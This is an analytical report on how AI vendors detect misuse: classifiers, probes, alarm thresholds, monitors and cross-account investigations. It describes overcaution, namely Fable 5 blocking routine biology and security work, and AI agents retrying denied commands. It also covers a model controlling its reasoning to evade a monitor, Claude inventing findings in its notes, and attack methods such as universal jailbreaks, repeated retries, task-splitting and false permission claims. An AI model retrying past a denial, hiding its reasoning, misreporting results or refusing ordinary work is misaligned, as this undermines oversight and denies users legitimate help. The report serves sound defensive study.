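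All conversations also go through a two-tier check. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI considers the model most dangerous. If it does, a language model called a safety reasoner determines which category of OpenAI's written policy the answer falls under and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's checks mainly for topic. A microbiologist's routine questions will therefore trigger OpenAI's first tier repeatedly, and the second tier determines whether the answers are blocked.

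Anthropic uses its written rules to shape training examples, so changing the rules means generating new examples and training again, whereas OpenAI's safety reasoner can apply a revised policy directly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that this lets OpenAI update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, but that the reasoning takes more computing power and time. The extra computing power and time are a good reason to use the reasoner only in the second tier.

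OpenAI reported that its system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8 percent of high-risk biology examples and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity examples in a test. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline examples, so the system doesn't necessarily miss a fifth of all cyber misuse. These figures, known as recall, don't measure how often the system flags harmless work.

The breakdown of these figures suggests that cybersecurity is harder because when a dangerous request looks like ordinary programming, the answer usually does too. In biology, the system caught 87.7 percent from the prompts and 89.7 percent from the answers, and the overall figure was about five points better than either. In cybersecurity, it caught 74.9 percent from the prompts and 79.8 percent from the answers, and the overall figure was barely higher.

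OpenAI also measured how much blocking limits what a jailbroken model can do. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same share as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0 percent, and after OpenAI patched the weakness, it solved none. Long tasks probably help the defender, since a single detection can stop the work.

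The drop to zero applies to that one jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's thinking and see each classifier's verdict, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

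Astra's safeguards are stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, listed requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of them, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers focused on cyberattacks and checked only the model's inputs, leaving its outputs for later work.

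In Google's two-stage design, the probe's score settles a case if it is very high or very low. Only uncertain cases go to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to classify the request. This saves more computing than Anthropic's design, which sends every high score for a second check, but it leaves users with no second check on the probe's confident mistakes. With about 8 percent of cases going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty margins were wide.

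The table compares three of the tested classifiers. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input. The improved probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and uses the highest average.

| Test inputs | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
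| Very long harmless inputs, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long inputs, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The improved probe does well on plain requests and badly on disguised ones. It misses about a quarter of attacks that build up over several turns, and more than two-fifths of attacks that another model has rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has released several generations of Gemini since 2.5, so the exact rates are out of date. A vendor that relies on a probe alone would still need to check for this weakness.

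### Long files and scattered parts

Google's long test inputs were padded with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simple probe missed nearly every attack in them because it used the mean score of all the tokens in an input. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every token around it scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens, the mean is 4.5, which clearly signals an attack. With 899,900 harmless tokens, the mean is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless file.

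Using only the highest-scoring token solves that problem but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens one or two will probably look suspicious. One such probe caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones. Averaging the scores in each ten-token window and using the highest average is a workable compromise. A vendor can also train the probe directly on long inputs, which also gave good results but made training 22 times as expensive.

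Google has therefore made real progress on long files, at least when the harmful request is in one piece. Its researchers inserted each request whole, at the beginning or end of the code or just before the last repository. *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds little about long files, because its comparison of probes and classifiers used conversations of at most 20,000 tokens.

Anthropic's exchange classifier helps detect requests whose pieces someone has scattered through a codebase. Anthropic found that such a request often becomes detectable once the answer begins, because the reassembled text resembles the codes and ciphers that its classifiers have learned to block.

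This works when everything that makes up the harmful result appears in the conversation, but with software it may never all appear there. A developer can ask for a dozen functions that are each unremarkable, then later write the program that calls them in a particular order, or get it from another model. OpenAI's threat model includes this kind of misuse, in which a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. During conversations, OpenAI responds by giving its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. For other accounts, finding the connection depends mostly on later analysis of stored conversations.

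### Intent that isn't in the text

A backup program and ransomware can both list a company's files, encrypt them, copy them to another machine and delete the originals. Their code may be almost identical, but using ransomware is a crime because the owner of the files didn't agree to it.

For Google's tests, experts collected harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous breach happened or requests to check code for vulnerabilities. Flash wrongly flagged 14 percent of them, compared with 0.3 percent of ordinary coding requests. A better classifier could avoid some of these errors, but no classifier can distinguish a hired tester from an attacker when both send the same words.

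Vendors can get around this only by giving the safeguard information from outside the conversation. OpenAI has trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher-risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use security work (work that helps both defenders and attackers) that it would normally do, so the account's history affects the answer to the current question. This is a sensible use of that history, but it won't catch a careful attacker with a new account, and a tester whose past work looked alarming will get a less useful model.

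### Tool calls that show their effect only when they run

Besides writing text, an agent runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other systems, and the wording of a command may reveal little about its effect. An instruction to run a project's setup script looks the same whether the script installs a library or sends the company's passwords to an outsider. Classifiers may not have read the script, or the script may take its target from a settings file that someone recently changed.

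Neither Anthropic's question-and-answer tests nor Google's input-only study measures how well a safeguard handles this. OpenAI comes closest with what it calls a misalignment monitor, which it runs on Astra. The monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions alongside the conversation and looks for steps the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or moving sensitive data without permission. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the work.

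The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step beforehand, so OpenAI warns that a harmful action can take place before the monitor intervenes. Pausing works better for text than for actions, because the system can withhold a suspicious sentence but can't restore a database the agent has already deleted. The alternative, making the agent wait for approval before every command, would slow down a job with hundreds of commands.

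Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor in its Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. In its newer Responses interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks them and can alert the customer, but it can't link them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

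The monitor is also meant to catch agents that exceed their instructions. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a server and the agent obeys, it has done what the user asked, so OpenAI has to rely on the misuse classifiers and the model's own refusals. The monitor is more useful when an agent attempts a bypass that nobody requested. OpenAI tested for this by having an automatic reviewer deny an agent's command and recording what the agent did next. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 7.3 percent of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command despite being told not to. Astra never tried to get round it. The log of a run with such retries would show a denial followed by a series of slightly different attempts, much like the log of a program searching for a jailbreak, although the user may have asked for nothing improper.

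Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal every attempt. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could, and that it can sometimes avoid detection when testers tell it to. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests, so these findings are mainly a reason not to treat the reasoning as a complete record.

False alarms disrupt agents more than chats. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, possibly after running for hours.

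### Instruction files with real authority

The published tests that come closest to covering instruction files measure whether a model respects the ranking of its instructions. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of user attempts to override the system prompt or the developer's instructions. Astra also resisted 99.79 percent of hostile instructions in outside material, such as a web page, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor.

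These are very good results, but both tests measure whether text with little authority can override text with more. An instruction file in a software project usually does have authority, because the person who wrote it owns the project and is entitled to tell the agent how to work. If the file contains an instruction to scan a list of servers and a statement that the client has approved the test, an agent that complies is respecting the ranking of authority, as vendors train it to do. Neither the model nor the classifier can check the contract to see whether the client really gave approval.

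Some existing methods help a little. Anthropic varied the system prompts in its 2025 training examples, which should make its classifiers better at recognising a forbidden request under unfamiliar standing instructions. An exchange classifier that processes the file together with the agent's later output can also assess the resulting work, however the file words the request. But a classifier that accepted every claim of permission would be trivial to defeat, while rejecting all such claims would block professional testers who have told the truth. None of the tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe in these documents measures how often a safeguard makes either mistake with an instruction file. Until a vendor publishes such a test, a reviewer who finds a claim of permission in a flagged file will have to check with the person who supposedly gave permission.

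## Setting the alarm threshold

A classifier scores each exchange, and the vendor chooses the threshold score at which the system blocks it. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate classifier usually flags many more harmless exchanges than attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a vendor handles 10 million conversations, and 1,000 of them (one in 10,000) contain a real attempt to get past a safeguard. If the classifier catches 95 percent of these, it raises 950 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,999,000 conversations, it raises 49,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of the 50,945 alarms would then be real.

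Only 1.9 percent of alarms therefore come from attempts, even though 95 percent of attempts set off an alarm. A reviewer who assumes a flagged conversation is 95 percent likely to be an attack will wrongly suspect the user in nearly every case.

This is one reason vendors send flagged conversations to a second check. Suppose that check keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 2 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 855 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 46 percent of the remaining alarms are real, and the vendor still catches 85.5 percent of all attempts. The second check misses 95 more attempts but clears roughly 49,000 harmless conversations. To get a similar share of real alarms from the first classifier alone, the vendor would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.01 percent. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has two stages and refused 0.05 percent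 of real traffic.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on who sends the requests. If one conversation in 100 were an attempt, about two-thirds of the same classifier's alarms would be real before any second check. An alarm on an account with a suspicious history is therefore more likely to be real than the same alarm on an ordinary account. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests.

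In the original example, the classifier stops about 53 harmless conversations for every real attempt it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attempt could have led to and what happens to the 53 users. If the attempt could have led to a biological weapon and the users only get an answer from a weaker model, the trade-off looks reasonable, but banning all 53 would be indefensible.

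### How retries help an attacker

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent, so the attacker has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the vendor cuts the chance per try to 0.1 percent, the attacker still has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding within 200 tries.

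Real attempts are not independent, which helps the defender somewhat. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, rising to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. Presumably some test scenarios were much harder than others, so repeating the attack on them achieved little. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and the exact rates matter less than how far they rose with repetition.

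A classifier's catch rate on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a determined attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test that allows retries. An automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model to complete a task such as a simulated ransomware attack. It learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

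Real attackers also learn from being blocked, which gives a vendor a reason to hide its safeguards. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and have very few false positives. It then made the restrictions visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". That seems right, since a user who doesn't know about a block can't appeal against it or switch to another model. But a vendor that tells users about its safeguards has to accept some false positives.

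Vendors can also make retries more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only for those in biology, AI development and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), where its false-positive rates are lowest. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free if the model hasn't started answering. Charging for them would often bill honest developers for the classifier's mistakes.

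### The four categories of cyber request

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity work, mainly by how much each helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software | Block everything |
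| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until it can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

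Permitted and prohibited tasks can be closely related. Taking malware apart to understand it is benign, but debugging it is prohibited, and an analyst with a sample that won't run may need to do both. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but blocks them because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

The safety margin covers part of the low-risk dual-use category and part of the benign one, because it depends on the classifier's confidence that a request is safe. A benign request to tidy up a login page may therefore pass, while a benign request to fix a known flaw may fail because the bug report describes how to exploit it.

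Anthropic calls a block a "false positive" only when the classifier wasn't intended to block that kind of request. The classifier is intended to block high-risk dual-use work, which includes penetration testing, so blocking a penetration tester counts as correct even if the tester has a signed contract. Published false-positive rates can therefore leave out many of the professionals who complain most about being blocked.

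Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest task to classify. Under the original scheme, its category depended on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody can know before finding it. Since Opus 5, Anthropic has used a simpler rule for its new models. They may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. But a classifier can usually identify the file type from the request, so the rule should be much easier to apply consistently.

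### What the wide margin cost Fable 5's users

Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch and knew that this would frustrate users. At release, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If they triggered in 5 percent of sessions and one session in 10,000 contained a real attempt, at least 499 of every 500 sessions that triggered them contained no real attempt.

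The blocks were also unevenly distributed, which the average does not show. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test run around the launch, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
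| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36 percent is a poor guide to ordinary use, because half the subjects came from biology, chemistry and medicine. Fifteen questions per subject is also too few to rank high-school biology above virology with much confidence. But the results leave little doubt that the classifier was blocking biology in general, not just dangerous biology. Anthropic later confirmed that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

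In this test, each block came back as an error. According to the measurement's write-up, a single error like this can stop the whole job when one AI agent delegates work to others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests how much it helps to have another model take over blocked requests. Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent if refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On a set of agent tasks where Opus 4.8 took over the blocked ones, Fable's pass rate was 22.8 percent on the tasks it did itself and 22.0 percent overall.

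Security professionals complained as soon as Fable came out. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo found that just asking for secure code got users moved to the weaker model. He said the filter was largely "keyword based", according to AIChief.

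The exam test casts some doubt on that explanation, since none of its computer security questions set off the classifier, though they were full of security vocabulary. Those questions tested concepts and required only a letter as an answer, whereas the researchers were working with code and technical write-ups. The classifier may have been reacting to material that someone could use in an attack. That would be more sensible than matching keywords, but it would still flag people whose work involves such material. The new classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June then made false alarms more common in routine coding.

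### Narrowing the biology classifier

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revised classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and then retrained the classifier.

Users can now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and it can help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable ready for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic points out that the same work can have medical or dangerous uses. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after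 isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The 85 percent figure implies that Anthropic is now willing to answer most of the biology requests it blocked at launch. It doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. A vendor can reduce false positives by moving the threshold and accepting more misses, so outsiders need both the false-positive rate and the miss rate to tell whether a classifier has improved. The rewritten rules and the retraining suggest that this one has. The classifier had blocked every high-school biology question in the exam test, but by September biology was among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates.

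### Figures for later models

Cybersecurity has improved less evenly. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic predicted that the model's cyber classifiers would intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them, so Anthropic could block less.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in September, on a sample of cyber-related traffic from older models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it had for Opus 5 because the new model is better at hacking.

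Very few of the mistaken blocks seem to come from the model's own training. Anthropic also tested its models with the classifiers off, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34 percent in the Claude app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The same tests show that a model that refuses fewer harmless requests can also handle fewer harmful ones safely. Through the API, Fable 5.1 handled 94.7 percent of harmful requests safely, down from 96.9 percent for Fable 5. In the app, it matched Fable 5 on harmful requests, at 99.5 percent, while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the trade-off can sometimes be avoided.

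The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. On its help page for all three Fable models, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, although the models can help with routine security tasks.

### Whether to block too much at launch

Anthropic's main argument for starting with broad safeguards is that it would otherwise have had to delay the model. Building a precise classifier takes several rounds of testing, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have held Fable 5 back by weeks or months. The revised classifier arrived about two months after the launch, which supports that estimate. In the meantime, programmers and accountants could use Fable 5, and biologists got answers from the model they would have been using if the launch had been delayed.

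A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful, because more of them get answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. The same technique might produce something harmful if the margin were narrow.

Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report on the Fable 5 bypass, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that a classifier that interrupts routine coding and debugging leaves software less secure, because defenders do that work every day. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and attackers can use open-weight and foreign models that the restrictions don't affect. She compares the situation to the 1990s, when US export controls led browser makers to ship weak encryption, which criminals then exploited. She also believes other American vendors are under pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government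 doesn't single them out. She accepts that some guardrails should stay, and mainly wants to remove the ones most likely to obstruct defenders.

Her argument about other models also applies to defenders. If attackers can find the same bugs with a weaker model, so can defenders, who then lose little by being moved to Opus 4.8. Defenders lose most on tasks where Fable is much better than the alternatives, but attackers would also gain most from using it on those tasks. For these tasks, it makes more sense to verify who the defenders are than to loosen the classifier for everyone.

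The objection is much stronger for ordinary programming. A developer who wants Fable to debug a payment system may lose access to the better model because the code mentions authentication, and this makes nobody safer. Despite his complaints, Suiche thought such mistakes were understandable early on and expected the guardrails to evolve. That is a fair defence of a temporary margin, but it gets weaker with each release that still blocks routine work. A vendor that launches with a wide margin should therefore publish how often it blocks harmless requests in each field and how many harmful ones it misses, so users can see whether the margin is shrinking.

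## Detecting patterns across sessions and accounts

A classifier's threshold applies to one exchange at a time, so even a well-chosen threshold misses attempts that are recognizable only across several exchanges. A vendor has to keep conversations for a while and compare them to catch these attempts.

### Signs that appear only in aggregate

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works, which researchers call best-of-N jailbreaking. Each variation may look like a clumsy question on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists such attacks, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as a reason for storing prompts. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The safeguards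 rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Recognising the requests as one experiment would have given a vendor some warning of that campaign.

An operation can also do harm even when each of its messages looks acceptable. The same threat report describes a group of dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas run by Claude. Customers paid to keep chatting, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The system prompt resembled that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

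Speed is a weaker sign of misuse than it used to be. Several requests a second, all night, come from a program, but companies now run agents like that every day. Speed matters more when it conflicts with what the vendor knows about the account, for example if someone suddenly starts using a small design studio's API key to scan servers around the clock.

Accounts may also share payment cards, email providers or network addresses. A company can pay for fifty employees with one card, and everyone in its office may use the same network address, so these two links together prove very little. If the accounts also load the same unusual instruction file about avoiding detection, an innocent explanation is much less likely. A reviewer should therefore check whether each link is separate evidence or whether one ordinary fact, such as a shared employer, explains them all.

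### How vendors search stored conversations

Vendors start with automated analysis because there is too much text for people to read. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to measure how common different uses are. Its account-level analysis works from summaries of individual interactions, so it may miss misuse if a summary omits an important detail. For example, a summary might record that Claude wrote a program to copy files but not whose files they were.

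Anthropic also checks accounts for departures from typical usage, such as sudden spikes in activity. Its investigators compare internal records with public code repositories and industry reports, and monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. These sources can reveal misuse that the classifiers missed.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over misuse of that service, describes how individual flags can lead to a decision about a customer. Classifiers label harmful prompts and answers by category and severity. Other algorithms then examine the customer's pattern of use, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Authorised employees may read the flagged material and confirm or correct the labels. Once the confirmed abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft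 emails the customer.

A risk score based on such counts must account for the customer's total traffic. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of requests, a company that sends two million will generate about 1,000 false alarms. Forty flags would be remarkably few for that company but would need urgent attention if they came from only fifty requests. But dividing by traffic makes it easier for someone with a stolen key to hide among a busy company's ordinary requests, so a vendor needs to compare each account with its own past activity as well as with other accounts.

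Human investigators can follow leads that a score doesn't capture, and what they learn can improve the automated checks. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study of banned cyber users through automated safeguards and human investigations. It then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to detect the behaviour it had seen in the most dangerous accounts.

### Identity checks

Identity checks can help a vendor confirm who is behind an account and where that person is. Anthropic can require one when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail to verify.

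Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* reproduces two versions of Anthropic's help page on identity verification. Users may have to verify their identity to access certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. They need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform but doesn't store copies.

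Identity checks make it harder to run thousands of accounts under false names, but they don't show what a verified person intends to do. Honest users can also fail them because of a blurry photo or an expired passport. Criminals can take over an account after its owner has passed. Anthropic's threat report describes a group that captured victims' sessions on other services just after the victims had verified them. The checks also don't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key works for whoever has it.

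### An espionage campaign disguised as security testing

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

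The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. They also divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to "the sustained nature of the attack", but doesn't explain which system detected it or how much activity that took. It acknowledges that the deception lasted long enough for the group to launch its campaign, so the safeguards that judged each request failed to prevent the attack, and later analysis caught it.

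The logs then showed how heavily the group relied on automation. At peak times, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps.

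A real security firm with a capable agent could produce much the same traffic. The list of targets is better evidence, because a tester normally has permission from the owner of each system, and few firms would test private companies and government agencies in several countries at once. An analyst could see the range of targets only by comparing sessions, since the group kept its work on different targets separate.

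Claude also kept detailed notes throughout the campaign, recording the systems it had found and the credentials it had collected. Such notes are useful to investigators but have to be verified, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work. An investigator who trusted every note could have told an organisation it had been breached when it hadn't.

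Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts immediately can warn the remaining operators, but leaving the accounts active while Claude was attacking real networks would have been hard to justify. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

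### Tracing Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys had been stolen, and Microsoft has not established exactly how the thieves obtained all of them. Microsoft calls the network behind the scheme Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into people who created the software, people who adapted and supplied it, and people who used it. The software sent users' requests to Azure with stolen keys and helped users get around the content filters. Users made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

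Microsoft could trace the affected keys only to its own customers, and the people making the images reached Azure through the group's relay server. The images contained metadata identifying Azure as their source, but the group's software could remove it. Much of the evidence about who was responsible therefore had to come from outside the image service.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. A company spokesperson quoted in ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services* said Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators for analysis. The court also allowed Microsoft to gather evidence from others more quickly than usual. When the filings became public in January, members speculated about one another's identities in channels Microsoft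 was monitoring. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other people.

By late February 2025 Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The emails may have been useful leads, but the senders had an obvious motive to mislead. The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings. Tracing the group took about seven months and required powers that only a court could grant. A vendor is unlikely to do the same for an ordinary jailbreak.

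Microsoft also found three users who had entered its systems through the network but did not appear to have made any prohibited content. Investigators could find these users by searching for stolen keys but not by searching only for harmful images, which is a good reason to investigate unauthorised access separately from what people do with it.

### One organisation behind thousands of accounts

The Storm-2139 users concealed themselves by using other people's accounts. In the 2026 distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes, a single organisation could look like thousands of separate customers. Anthropic attributes these campaigns to Chinese AI labs, which it accuses of evading its regional restrictions and training their own models on Claude's answers and hidden reasoning. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and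 July.

The table gives Anthropic's figures for four campaigns and the average calculated from them, assuming the traffic was spread evenly across the accounts.

| Organisation named by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in one day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
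| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

The real traffic was probably uneven, but an account that sends six or thirteen requests a day looks like one person using a chatbot. A developer with a coding agent could plausibly send even 860. A per-account activity limit would have caught little of the Xiaomi or Moonshot traffic without also blocking ordinary users.

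Anthropic looks for irregular activity and uses metadata to link accounts to proxy services, which relay requests for other people. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic so that it can act against the whole network. Nearly 5,000 of the accounts it links to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential internet connections. This combination across thousands of accounts is much more suspicious than any one of these alone, which many honest people use for privacy. The requests also contained the same fixed instruction, which an analyst could use to group them.

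When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. This is the main weakness of banning accounts one by one, although seeing the same work resume elsewhere soon after a ban can help investigators.

Linking accounts to a proxy service is easier than proving who used it. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Organisations that buy access from the same reseller can share an account without working together. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it hasn't published the metadata behind them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The evidence for a large, coordinated operation is stronger than the public evidence for who ran each part of it.

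The investigation also exposed the private information of people uninvolved in the campaigns. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. Anthropic's investigators found internal company documents and working passwords in these requests.

### Short retention and missing data

These methods work only on data the vendor still holds. By default, OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for the same period, then normally deletes it, except for flagged material and anything it must keep by law. If investigators discover a campaign two months after it began, they may have the early requests only if a classifier flagged them at the time. An attacker who waits more than a month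 between steps also benefits, because the records of earlier steps may have been deleted.

Some business customers have agreements under which the vendor stores none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so it may know that an account triggered forty alarms. But its staff can't check how many were false without the text, and this is a serious gap because most alarms may be false.

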